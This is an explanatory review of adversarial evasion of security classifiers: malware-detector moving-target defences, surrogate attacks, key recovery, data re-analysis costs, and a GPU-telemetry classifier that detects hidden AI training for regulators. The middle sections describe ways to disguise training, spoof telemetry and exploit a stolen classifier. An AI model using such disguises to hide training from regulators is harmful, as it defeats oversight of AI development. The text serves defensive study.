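They also sent each successful disguise to the same defence 100 times. Against DeepMTD, MTDeep and Morphence, every disguise got through every time. Against StratDef, disguises from the black-box surrogate attack got through on average 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. The SLEIPNIR figure is about what the two-detector example gives for an attack that evades one detector, while the DREBIN figure is closer to the result for an attack that evades both.

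StratDef's predictions also varied little when Rashid and Such sent it the same items repeatedly, by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. If its models' predictions differ that rarely, the theory predicts that a surrogate can copy it with only a small error.

Against the defences that changed their answers, surrogates trained on the defender's training data often did worse than surrogates trained on a much smaller set of the defence's own verdicts. Rashid and Such suggest that the verdicts capture how a particular defence behaves, which the training data can't. A defender who guards the training data but answers every query may therefore be giving attackers the more useful information.

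Applying identical changes to many programs worked only 20% of the time on DREBIN and less than 5% of the time on the other two collections. This favours the defender, because an attacker would usually have to tailor the changes to each program.

These tests changed lists of features and did not build working malware. Rashid and Such allowed only changes that should leave a program working, but Šrndić and Laskov found that changing one feature in a real PDF can change others. Real attackers might therefore do somewhat worse than the simulated ones.

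For a defender who switches features, the results are more a warning than a direct test. When an attacker adds a harmless program's features to malware, every model in these four pools takes all of the additions as input. If each model used different features, some of the additions would not be among its inputs and so would not help the malware evade it. That should make it harder to evade the whole pool, but *MAB-Malware* found that files disguised against one classifier often evaded another that used different features.

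### Larger pools, faster renewal and fewer queries

Adding more models or feature sets doesn't seem to help by itself. In Rashid and Such's tests, DeepMTD had more models than StratDef or Morphence and was easier to evade. Rashid and Such recommend mixing different types of model, such as random forests and support vector machines as well as neural networks. Feature sets can differ more deeply than model types, but there may be few good ones. The phishing pages that Sethi and Kantardzic examined allowed only two separate sets. Khasawneh and colleagues suggest keeping a large collection of candidate features and measurement windows and using a random part of it at any one time, so that the adversary never faces the same pool for long, but they leave this idea for future research.

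Another defence is to keep replacing the pool of models. Amich and Eshete (2021) argue for this in *Morphence* because an adversary who sees enough answers can work out which model gives which. Their system classifies images with a pool of ten models, each made by adding random noise to a neural network's parameters and retraining the network on altered images, such as rotated or shifted ones. Some are also trained on simulated attacks. The most confident model answers each query, and a new pool replaces the old one after 1,000 queries.

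On handwritten digits, Morphence beat a single network trained on simulated attacks by an average of about 55% across three kinds of attack. On small colour photographs, it was about 41% better against one kind and only about 2% better against the other two. However, the attackers given full access to a model were given the original network, not the ten models made from it. An adversary who expected the defence would have attacked those ten models.

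The defender can't renew the pool as often as they like, because each new one takes time to build. If K pools are waiting, each pool serves Q queries, a query takes t seconds and building a pool takes T seconds, Amich and Eshete require that

K × Q × t > T

so that the supply never runs out. With five pools waiting, a tenth of a second per query and an hour to build a pool, each pool must serve more than 7,200 queries. An attacker who needs 100 queries would be finished long before that. To replace the pool every 100 queries, the defender would have to build a new one in under 50 seconds. A busy service has one advantage, which is that other people's queries count too, so the attacker's 100 might be spread over several pools. An attacker who tests disguises on their own copy of an antivirus program doesn't have that problem.

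Limiting each user's queries slows an attacker's probing, but perhaps not enough. On DREBIN and AndroZoo, surrogate models trained on only two of the defence's answers produced disguises that worked about 40% of the time. On AndroZoo, the success rate passed 80% against most of the moving defences after about 100 answers. An attacker could spread 100 queries over several accounts, and an attacker who has their own collection of labelled programs may not need any.

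Rashid and Such think a moving defence should also record queries and look for signs of an attack in progress, such as a long series of nearly identical items, so that it can change its behaviour when it matters most. They also advise checking that the defence really moves once it is running. Two of the four defences did not, although they were designed to.

### Recovering the secret

Rashid and Such advise defenders to assume that an adversary will discover the settings of a moving defence. When they sent Morphence the same item 10,000 times, its answer changed only at multiples of 1,000 queries, which revealed roughly how often it replaced its pool of models. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next replacement. Rashid and Such therefore recommend triggering changes after a set time or at random, rather than by users' queries alone.

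An attacker may be able to recover the secret key of a detector such as KIDS without trying every possible key. The key is the set of byte values at which KIDS splits packets. Each of the 256 values can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys. But if the attacker can make packets whose verdict depends on whether one particular value is in the set, they can test the values one at a time and recover the whole key after 256 tests. A good cipher prevents this because a nearly right guess looks no different from a completely wrong one. A detector can't easily work that way, since it has to give similar packets similar scores to recognise normal traffic.

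## What happened when a classifier that monitors AI chips was copied?

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that monitors graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and judges whether a chip is training an AI model. The simulated attacker had the classifier itself, whereas an attacker who recovers a key or trains a surrogate has to work from the classifier's answers. Over five rounds, the attacker looked for ways to disguise training, and a defender retrained the classifier and twice added features.

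### Why a regulator would want to recognise training

A government could restrict the training of powerful AI models without restricting everything else that GPUs do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, has proposed an international agreement of this kind. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists physics simulation, graphics rendering and inference (running a trained model) among the uses that would stay unrestricted. The same chip can do any of these or train a model, so a regulator who knows where every chip is still doesn't know which ones are training models.

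Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One rents GPUs from a cloud company and hides the training from that company, and the other owns the data centre and hides the training from a regulator. A developer who rents might split a large training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The companies can't add up the parts unless each recognises its part as training.

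### Nine readings and 166 features

NVIDIA's GPUs can report how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip. Rahman and Tajdari collected these nine readings once a second. The readings don't include the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

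More detailed measurements can slow a job down far more. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a profiler, a tool programmers normally use to find out why code runs slowly. Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. *Wave*'s accuracy of 87–93% isn't directly comparable with that of a classifier that looks for training, because *Wave* distinguishes families of AI models during inference.

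Rahman and Tajdari compute 166 features from each stretch of 5 to 60 seconds. Ordinary statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread of each reading, make up 117 of them. Others describe patterns over time, such as whether the power rises and falls at regular intervals. They found they needed such patterns because a simpler measure, how much arithmetic a program does per byte of memory it moves, could not separate the classes. On this measure, 101 of 286 configurations that involved no training fell within the range typical of training.

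The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The remaining 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The classifier is a random forest with 400 trees.

The version Rahman and Tajdari recommend for actual use makes two decisions. It first uses all the features to decide whether the chip is doing AI work. If so, it decides between training and inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. For example, this second stage can use a rise and fall in power every two seconds, but not whether power averages 300 or 600 watts. Dropping the levels should stop the classifier from memorising how much power particular chips use, and stop an evader from passing simply by matching the levels of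 a chip designed for inference. The reasoning is sensible, but they don't report how the second stage performs with the levels put back, so the benefit of dropping them is unknown.

### Five rounds of evasion

In each round, the researchers designed new disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, then strengthened the classifier in response. The table shows how much of the disguised training each classifier detected. For the last column, they trained the new classifier on all the disguises except the one they were testing.

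| Round | General approach of the evader | Detected by previous classifier | Defender's response | Detected afterwards, disguise left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change how heavily the chip is used | 6–96% | Retrain | 59–100% |
| 2 | Use less memory or imitate other work | 20–95% | Retrain | 80–100% |
| 3 | Make training look like inference | 48–57% | Retrain and add energy and power-memory features | 87–100% |
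| 4, one GPU | Combine earlier methods | 83–100% | Retrain | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spread the signs of training across chips | 71–100% | Retrain | 100% |
| 5 | Use the round 4 classifier to find weaknesses | 6–100% | Retrain, add memory-plateau features and collect more ordinary inference | 43–87% |

When the training data did include the disguise, the new classifier detected it 100% of the time in every round.

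The defender changed the features only in rounds 3 and 5. Retraining had been enough for most of the disguises in the first two rounds, but the round 3 disguises mixed training with inference so closely that the existing classifier missed about half of them, so the defender added total energy use and the correlation between power and memory use. In round 5, the defender added features that measure how much a program's memory use grows at the start and how soon it levels off, because an evader had manipulated memory use to hide this growth.

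Rahman and Tajdari made both changes in response to attacks that had already succeeded. They didn't switch among feature sets, keep any in reserve or change them on a schedule, so the study can't show whether doing so would have made the stolen copy less useful.

### What the stolen copy was worth

The evader had a copy of the round 4 classifier, so it could see which features the classifier relied on and test disguises privately. The best disguise evaded the classifier 94% of the time, but the classifier caught some other disguises every time.

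After the defender responded, the researchers tested the classifier on two families of disguised attack, leaving each out of the training data in turn. It detected an average of 87% of attacks in the family that updated all of a model's parameters, but only 43% in the family that used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves fainter traces. When one family was left out, the classifier could still learn from the other, which was similar in several ways. A completely new kind of attack might therefore evade detection more often.

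The evader had also designed both families against the old classifier, so the 43–87% range shows how well those disguises work against the new one. The evader did not get to try again with a copy of the new classifier. When Khasawneh and colleagues allowed this with their malware detectors, each retrained detector caught the previous disguises but missed the next ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this gap and call for more rounds to find out whether an evader with a copy can always win.

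Rahman and Tajdari describe round 5 as a disaster in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. But an adversary might get a copy much more easily. Two countries that distrust each other would probably both want to inspect any classifier that could be used to accuse them of breaking a treaty. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their classifier and invited others to attack it, which is good for research but means that an evader wouldn't need to steal it. A regulator should probably plan for round 5 as the normal case.

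Exploiting some of the weaknesses doesn't require a copy of the classifier. One simple disguise from round 1 kept the chip lightly loaded. When the researchers left it out of the classifier's training data, the classifier detected it only 59% of the time. Across all 20 families of disguise, the classifier detected an average of 92.2% of AI training when the family was missing from its training data.

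The study's main accuracy figure, 98.2%, comes from an easier test, in which the classifier's training data could include other runs of the same kind as those held out. The classifier recognised 98.9% of AI training and raised false alarms on 3.1% of everything else. If it checked a new 30-second window every 15 seconds, it would raise about seven false alarms an hour on each chip doing permitted work, or about 7,000 across 1,000 such chips. A regulator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this wouldn't help much if certain harmless programs set off the alarm repeatedly.

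The perfect scores on familiar disguises are also hard to reconcile with this test. The researchers report 100% accuracy on new runs of undisguised work too. If both results were typical, the classifier should have made no mistakes overall. Perhaps they measured some of the perfect scores on runs in the classifier's training data, which a random forest with deep trees can largely memorise.

### Did the new features help, or just the new data?

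The defender also added training data in both rounds where they added features, so the improvement from the features alone is unknown. Retraining without new features worked well in round 4, so retraining alone might have accounted for much of the improvement in rounds 3 and 5. To find out, the researchers could have trained one classifier with only the new features and another with only the new data, then compared them with the versions that had neither or both.

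Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran nearly this comparison in a follow-up study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and measured the current about ten million times a second, instead of using the chip's own readings. They recorded five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on.

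They then tried four disguises. The hardest to detect was LoRA training mixed with a lot of inference. The parameter update took up only about 1% of each recording, so it barely affected features averaged over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a check for a brief, deep dip in the current with the frequencies typical of an update. The table shows how often the classifier detected this disguise, as 95% intervals across the 17 language models.

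| What the classifier trained on | Original features | With the check for dips |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Undisguised work and the other three disguises | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four disguises, tested on new language models | 86–100% | 100% |

The new measurement clearly helped more than retraining on other disguises did. It revealed a sign of training that the original features had averaged away, and it worked even for a classifier that had never trained on a disguised example. However, retraining on examples of the right disguise did nearly as well. This is consistent with the PDF malware experiments, where vaccination worked only against the attack it used.

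The comparison favours the new check in one respect. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing how this disguise evaded their classifier, and the evader had no chance to respond. They set its threshold so that it caused no additional false alarms on their undisguised recordings, but it did cause some when they calibrated it on one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest. (They also compare their results with an average of 98.2% for unfamiliar disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's study, but the correct figure is 92.2%.)

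### Why energy is costly to disguise

Rahman and Tajdari hope that energy features will remain useful after evaders have learned to fake the others. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model processes data and produces an output. A backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much computation, and roughly three times as much energy, as inference on it.

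An evader can spread this energy over more time or more chips, but cannot skip the backward pass without giving up this kind of training. If they limit each chip's energy use to what inference on the same text would need, they can train on only a third as much text, so a month's training would take three months or three times as many chips.

A power reading doesn't show how much text the chip processed, which weakens this argument. Inference on three million words uses about as much energy as training on one million, so a regulator would need to know how much inference to expect before judging whether the total energy was suspicious. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, though the limit becomes much tighter if an inspector can rerun the declared work and measure its energy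 use.

It is also unclear how Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses energy. The second stage, which tells training from inference, does not receive the average power. Over a window of fixed length, total energy is average power multiplied by time, so giving this stage total energy would bring back one of the levels that the researchers removed. They describe this stage as using only shapes and patterns over time. If so, the threefold difference in energy cannot directly help it tell training from inference, the decision for which that difference matters most.

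There is better evidence that disguises slow training down. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69% on four of their language models, compared with ordinary training of the whole model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Of eight ways to hide, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step evaded their detector. In small training experiments, this required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result, and over a day the simulated detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. The slower training and extra computation could make cheating unprofitable for a company, but a government that badly wanted a particular model might accept them.

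### Testing the classifier on a new chip

A regulator's classifier would also have to work on new GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It was 100% accurate on every model except the B200, where its accuracy was 99.80% according to their table and 99.4% according to their text.

Training on a single GPU model was much less reliable. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip were consistently more than 90% accurate on the others, but those trained on one of the three consumer chips often fell below 50% on data-centre chips, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on several GPU models can learn the patterns they share instead of those specific to one chip.

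Some of the tests on the ninth chip were easier than they sound, because the collection includes two versions of the A100 and two of the H100. Leaving out one version still left a very similar chip in the training data. The B200 is a better test because it is the only data-centre chip of its generation in the collection, although the training data included two consumer chips from that generation.

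The new-hardware results also appear to cover only undisguised work. An evader could use an unfamiliar disguise on an unfamiliar chip, and the study doesn't report how well the classifier would handle both at once.

A classifier can transfer badly even when the chip model stays the same. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from the same model of GPU. The classifier trained on disguises caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every recording of a language model processing its prompt as training. The other raised false alarms on only 2.4% of those recordings but missed one of the three hidden training runs entirely. The software and measuring equipment differed between the studies, so a regulator would have to test changes in these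 as well as new chip models.

### Small machines and trusted readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with at most eight NVIDIA GPUs, not machines connected over a network or chips from AMD, Huawei or Google. The largest AI models train on thousands of chips across many machines. These larger runs may be easier to detect, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, even when it hadn't seen the disguise before. Rewriting the low-level programs that run on the GPU might allow better disguises, but the evaders in the study didn't try this.

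They also assume the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could report false numbers or replay readings from an earlier inference job while the chip trains a model. New features wouldn't help, since the defender would compute them from the same false readings. The researchers therefore call for hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before they leave the machine and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

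For the same reason, Rahman has proposed a further project on Manifund, a funding website, to monitor GPUs with outside sensors, including microphones, a thermal camera and a current probe. The original study gives a small hint that this could help. On a desktop computer, the researchers compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug. Several disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, which raised the power used by everything except the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings didn't include this extra power, so measurements at the wall socket could still reveal an evader who had perfected a disguise against those readings.

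Kimpson changed both what the classifier measures and what it learns. The operator declares what work a chip will do, an inspector records the current during that work, and the system raises an alarm at anything that looks different. It needs no examples of disguises, and an evader has to imitate the declared work rather than just look unlike training. On one H200, the system flagged at least 99.9% of recordings of hidden training across five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

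None of those evaders adapted to the system, and the system cannot distinguish training from other undeclared work. It also depends heavily on the inspector's recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work that set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting the best-hidden training run. It raised no extra false alarms to warn the inspector, and it still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a routine test with known training would not have revealed the problem.

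## What does it cost to re-analyse data when features or technology change?

Gargiulo and Kulp could add their check for brief dips in a chip's current because they still had detailed recordings. A defender who had kept only one power reading per second would have had to rerun every job.

Re-analysis is the work of applying new features to old data. It goes in this order:

1. Retrieve the raw data. To add the share of recipients who are strangers, the email filter's owner needs each old message's list of recipients and a record of who had written to the sender by then.
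2. Compute the new features for every training and test item.
3. Check the labels, and replace any that are wrong.
4. Train a classifier on the new features.
5. Reset the threshold. The third feature raised the score of every message that had a stranger among its recipients, so a threshold of 2 no longer blocks the same share of harmless mail.
6. Test the classifier on items newer than its training data, including disguised ones.
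7. Rescan items that the old classifier cleared, in case the new one recognises some of them as malicious.

### What stored feature values leave out

An email provider that stored only each message's number of links and account age cannot work out the share of recipients who are strangers, because neither number depends on the recipients. Users of public malware datasets have the same problem. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset covering 3.2 million files, with up to 2,568 features for each. The 2017 and 2018 versions of the feature set left out features such as the date of a program's signing certificate and the errors that occur when software tries to read the file. Nobody can calculate these from the feature values stored in the older datasets. Adding them requires the original files, which the creators of all three datasets have been unable to release. EMBER2024's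 creators published code that downloads its files from VirusTotal, but it works only with the right kind of VirusTotal account.

Computing old features for new files can be difficult too. The program that extracts the first two feature versions depends on outdated software that has become harder to install, so Joyce and colleagues rebuilt version 3 on a different file-reading library.

A defender can keep an intermediate version of the data, between the raw files and the final features. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, processed just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They listed every permission, function call, web address and similar item in the training apps, which gave 9.69 million possible features, and kept the 4,561 that varied enough between apps to be useful. They also published the full version, so other researchers can select different features without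 the apps. However, other researchers can add new apps only for testing, because new training apps would bring new items and change the list.

Most organisations could afford to keep the files they analyse, although feature values take up much less space. The 4,561 features for all of LAMDA's apps fit in 222 megabytes. If an organisation had 10 million files averaging one megabyte, the files would take up 10 terabytes, while 2,568 four-byte numbers for each would take up about 0.1 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the files would cost $200 a month and storing the features $2.

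Privacy rules may be a bigger obstacle than price, especially for email. European Union data protection law, for example, bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. If a provider deletes messages after 90 days, it can compute a new feature only for the last 90 days of mail. It could keep known spam for longer and delete mail it classified as harmless, but then it could not rescan that mail for spam it had missed.

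Re-analysis may require data that nobody collected. A stored file doesn't change, so a defender can examine it again later, but a record of what a program did while running exists only if somebody ran it and monitored it. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of 8,172 Android malware samples, includes run-time reports for only 48% of them. A defender could run the rest now, but malware that takes instructions from a server may do nothing once its owner has shut the server down.

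### The cost of re-analysing 10 million files

A rough formula for the cost is

cost = N × (g + e) × m + (L + A) × h × w + T + S

N is the number of items, g and e are the machine-hours needed to retrieve each one and extract its features, and m is the price of a machine-hour. L is the number of items analysts relabel, A is the number of alarms they check after the rescan, h is the hours they spend on each, and w is their hourly cost. T covers training, setting the threshold and testing, and S is what the defender has spent storing the raw data.

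Suppose a defender has 10 million files and has already cleared 8 million of them. The figures in the table are illustrative and assume that a machine-hour costs $0.10 and an analyst's hour costs $50.

| Task | Items | Time for each | Total time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract features by reading the file | 10 million | 2 seconds | 5,556 machine-hours | $560 |
| Extract features by running the file in a test environment | 10 million | 5 minutes | 833,000 machine-hours | $83,000 |
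| Relabel files | 20,000 | 10 minutes | 3,333 analyst-hours | $167,000 |
| Check false alarms, if the rescan wrongly flags 0.1% of cleared files | 8,000 | 10 minutes | 1,333 analyst-hours | $67,000 |

With 100 machines, reading the files would take a little over two days, and running them would take 347 days. The defender could rent more machines and finish sooner for about the same price. Analysts are harder to find at short notice, and they account for most of the cost even though they look at only 0.2% of the files when relabelling.

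Measured feature extraction times vary widely. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), reading a Windows file and preparing it for a classifier that works on raw bytes typically took 0.25 milliseconds. In *RansomTrack* (2026), translating a program into machine instructions and counting them took about 6.1 seconds, three times the illustrative figure.

*Malformer* (2026) gives timings for extracting several kinds of feature from the same 201,549 files on one desktop-class computer with 16 threads. Extracting the text of the machine instructions took 25 minutes, and working out which functions call which others took almost 17 hours. At those rates, the same computer would need about 20 hours to extract the instruction text from 10 million files and about 35 days to work out their function calls.

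The researchers also could not extract the map of function calls from 21% of the files, or the instruction text from 24% of the malware, compared with 5% of the harmless files. Malware authors can deliberately make their programs hard to take apart, so a defender who drops these failures from the training data may be dropping the files that matter most.

The resource-intensive features also didn't improve accuracy much. Malformer's classifier, which combined the instruction text and function calls with pictures and sounds made from each file's bytes, was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for an existing classifier that used only the raw bytes. The test used ordinary files, so it doesn't show which classifier would do better against an adversary who had learned the features.

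Re-analysis takes more time and storage when the programs have to be run. Khasawneh and colleagues needed several weeks on a small cluster of computers to record 3,554 programs for their hardware detectors, and the compressed recordings filled several terabytes. They stopped each program after 5,000 system calls or 15 million instructions, although they would have liked to run it for longer. A modern processor can execute 15 million instructions in about a hundredth of a second, but the recording software, which took up most of the time, tracks a program in great detail, much as the GPU profiler did. At roughly a gigabyte per program, recordings of 10 million programs would fill 10,000 terabytes and cost $200,000 a month to store at the price above.

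Some of the malware also tried to attack other machines and set off the university's intrusion alarms, until the researchers moved the experiment to a separate network. Haque and colleagues had similar trouble downloading malware. Their university's security tools treated the downloads as a breach, and they had to get approval and block the files from running. Their archive allowed only 40 downloads at a time, and they had to request 20% more apps than they needed because some would not download or unpack. A defender who already has the files avoids most of these problems.

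RansomTrack's researchers found that running a file for three seconds captured the behaviour their detector needed. Running 10 million files for that long would take 8,333 machine-hours instead of 833,000, plus the time to prepare a clean test machine for each file. But malware can easily wait more than three seconds before doing anything suspicious, and its developers would have a good reason to add that delay if they knew the limit.

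A safer way to save money is to run only some of the files. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes detectors that work in stages and send a file to run-time analysis only if the earlier stages, which need less computation, can't classify it with confidence. If the defender reads all 10 million files and runs the 5% that remain uncertain, the work falls from 833,000 machine-hours to about 47,000. However, malware disguised well enough to be confidently classified as harmless at an early stage will also skip run-time analysis. The defender would have some chance of noticing such malware by running a small random sample of the confidently cleared files.

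### Three reasons to re-analyse

How much of this work is necessary depends on what has changed.

| What has changed | Example | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Technology in the items being classified | Android replaces a function that apps use to read a phone's identity number | Collect and label new items |
| Adversaries' tools | Language models write phishing emails tailored to each victim | Obtain examples, test the current features on them, and rescan recent items |
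| Measuring tools | A better file reader or a faster current probe becomes available | Recompute features for all stored raw data |

New technology makes old data less representative, and recomputing features from old apps can't fix that. Haque and colleagues trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from later years. The classifier that did best on apps from the training period had an F1 score of 0.975 on those apps, but averaged only 0.595 for 2016–2017 and 0.472 for 2018–2025. The share of malware it missed rose from 1.7% to 50.5% and then 64.1%. False alarms became slightly rarer, so a defender who monitored only complaints about blocked apps would not have noticed the decline.

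The last average is less reliable than it looks because it weights every year equally. The dataset includes 46,355 malicious apps from 2020 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Some of the decline must reflect new kinds of malware as well as new Android technology, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Haque and colleagues chose the features using apps from every year, so the list included items that hardly existed in 2014. This didn't keep the classifiers accurate, because they had had no chance to learn what those items indicated. Retraining helped a great deal, and it worked better when it included old apps, even after the technology had changed. By 2024, a neural network that the researchers retrained each year on all the apps so far had an average F1 score of 0.879 across the years. One that continued training on only the newest year's apps scored 0.825, and one that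 also reviewed a small store of older apps scored 0.848.

New file formats can make some features meaningless. EMBER2024 used a feature set designed for Windows programs on Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs, but only 696 of the 2,568 features apply to those files. Those 696 still separated most malicious files from harmless ones. New chips pose a similar problem for a classifier that monitors GPUs, and the defender may need to collect new recordings.

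When adversaries get new tools, the existing features may still work. For instance, the phishing detector PiMRef caught most tailored emails without new training data. The defender should test the current classifier on examples of the new attack before developing new features.

A new measuring tool is the only change that may make the defender want to reprocess all the data, including data whose analysis seemed finished. It is also when having kept the raw data matters most.

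### How many labels does a defender need?

Changing the features doesn't make existing labels wrong, because a label describes the item itself. But many malware labels come from antivirus products, whose verdicts can change. When Haque and colleagues looked up their 369,906 malicious apps again, no product still flagged 2,985 of them. That was 0.8% of the total, but 5.2% of the apps from 2017. The researchers did not report how many apps first labelled harmless had since turned out to be malicious.

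New items need labels whichever features the classifier uses. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling a program means having experts take it apart or running it for a long time in a test environment, and neither is practical for every new file. Researchers therefore set a labelling budget, a fixed number of items that analysts will label each month, and look for the best way to use it.

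Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They tried budgets of 50 to 400 labels a month. Their method learns to place similar apps close together and selects apps that don't fit well with their neighbours for analysts to label. The table compares it with the best of several older methods, most of which select the apps whose classification is least certain. The analyst time assumes ten minutes per label, as before.

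| Labels a month | Analyst-hours a month | Older methods, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Older methods, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.634 | 0.799 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.884 | 0.904 | 0.683 | 0.801 |
| 200 | 33 | 0.885 | 0.927 | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| 400 | 67 | 0.893 | 0.935 | 0.768 | 0.858 |

Chen and colleagues report that their method cut the labelling work by a factor of eight, because on the earlier apps it did about as well with 50 labels as an older method did with 400. That is true, but the older methods also did nearly as well with 50 labels as with 400, so the extra 350 labels helped little. The results on the later apps are more impressive, because the new method with 50 labels beat every older method with 400.

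These budgets assume that analysts label samples immediately and without error, because Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts with VirusTotal verdicts collected long afterwards. More recent work uses similar budgets. For example, *SEED* (2026) tested 50 to 250 labels a month on three malware datasets.

Changing the features could make these budgets less adequate. Chen and colleagues found that neural networks did better when they continued training the previous month's model than when they trained a new one from scratch, probably because this gave the few new labels more influence. A model trained on one set of features usually can't continue training on another, so the defender has to start from scratch at least once.

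In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier could label new files itself. It labelled the files it was most confident about and was then retrained on those labels. They compared this with using labels from analysts, whom they simulated with the datasets' existing labels. The table gives the best method's F1 score on Windows files for each amount of labelling, with false positives held at 1%.

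| Labels for new files | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None, and no retraining | 0.663 |
| Classifier labels 10% | 0.603 |
| Classifier labels 80% | 0.561 |
| Analysts label 1% | 0.783 |
| Analysts label 10% | 0.904 |
| Analysts label all | 0.914 |

Retraining the classifier on its own labels was worse than not retraining it. The classifier repeated its old mistakes and became more confident in them. Adding a modest number of machine labels helped once analysts had labelled 1% or 2% of the files. *ADAPT* (2025) argues for machine labels as a stopgap, because users are exposed to undetected malware while the defender waits for analysts to label files.

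Having analysts label 10% of new files gave almost the same result as having them label everything. But the dataset contains 1.5 million files, so 10% is still up to 150,000 labels, or 25,000 hours at ten minutes each. That is far more than a budget of 400 a month.

None of these labelling experiments tested whether a language model could replace the analyst. A language model might do much better than a classifier that learns from its own guesses, but a defender should measure the language model's error rate on files with known labels before putting a lower h or w into the cost formula.

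### Features that survive a software update

A defender would need fewer labels if features stayed useful for longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to design such features with a system called APIGraph, described in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware*. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of functions that an operating system provides to apps. Many Android classifiers use calls to these functions as features.

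XLoader, a program that steals personal and banking data, shows why such features go out of date. One version sent the phone's identity number to the attacker's server through an ordinary web request. Later versions collected more identity numbers and sent them through other kinds of network connection, so the calls changed even though the program was still stealing the same sort of data. Changes to Android can also force programs to use different calls, as when Android replaced the function getDeviceId with two others.

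APIGraph groups functions that do similar things, and the classifier then uses the groups as features. It builds the groups in three steps:

1. It reads Android's official documentation and records how functions, classes, packages and permissions are related, for instance that one function replaces another or that both need permission to use the internet. One version of Android gave 67,209 entries and 121,345 relations.
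2. It assigns a list of numbers, or vector, to each entry and each type of relation. For a relation r from entry h to entry t, it adjusts the vectors to make ‖h + r − t‖² as small as possible. Functions that have the same relations to the same things end up with similar vectors.
3. It sorts the functions into 2,000 groups by the similarity of their vectors.

Two security experts spent about three days writing patterns to find relations in Android's documentation. When the next version added 834 functions and changed the descriptions of 989, the existing patterns covered them all.

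To measure the saving, the researchers trained four existing classifiers on apps from 2012 and ran them on apps from 2013 to 2018. Whenever a classifier's F1 score fell below 0.8, they labelled more apps and retrained it until the score reached 0.9.

| Classifier | Labels needed with original features | Labels needed with grouped features | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 22,411 | 14,999 | 33% |
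| DroidEvolver | 20,767 | 12,913 | 38% |
| Drebin | 167,005 | 6,173 | 96% |
| Drebin-DL | 28,408 | 9,292 | 67% |

Even the smallest reduction, 7,412 labels, would save about 1,235 analyst-hours at ten minutes per label, compared with roughly 50 hours to write the patterns. The Drebin result is less typical than it looks. With its original features, Drebin needed labels for more than half of the apps in the test, probably because it had difficulty reaching 0.9 and the procedure kept adding labels until it did. When the researchers instead gave every classifier labels for a fixed 1% of each month's apps, grouping raised Drebin's average F1 score from 0.69 to 0.86, a large but less dramatic gain.

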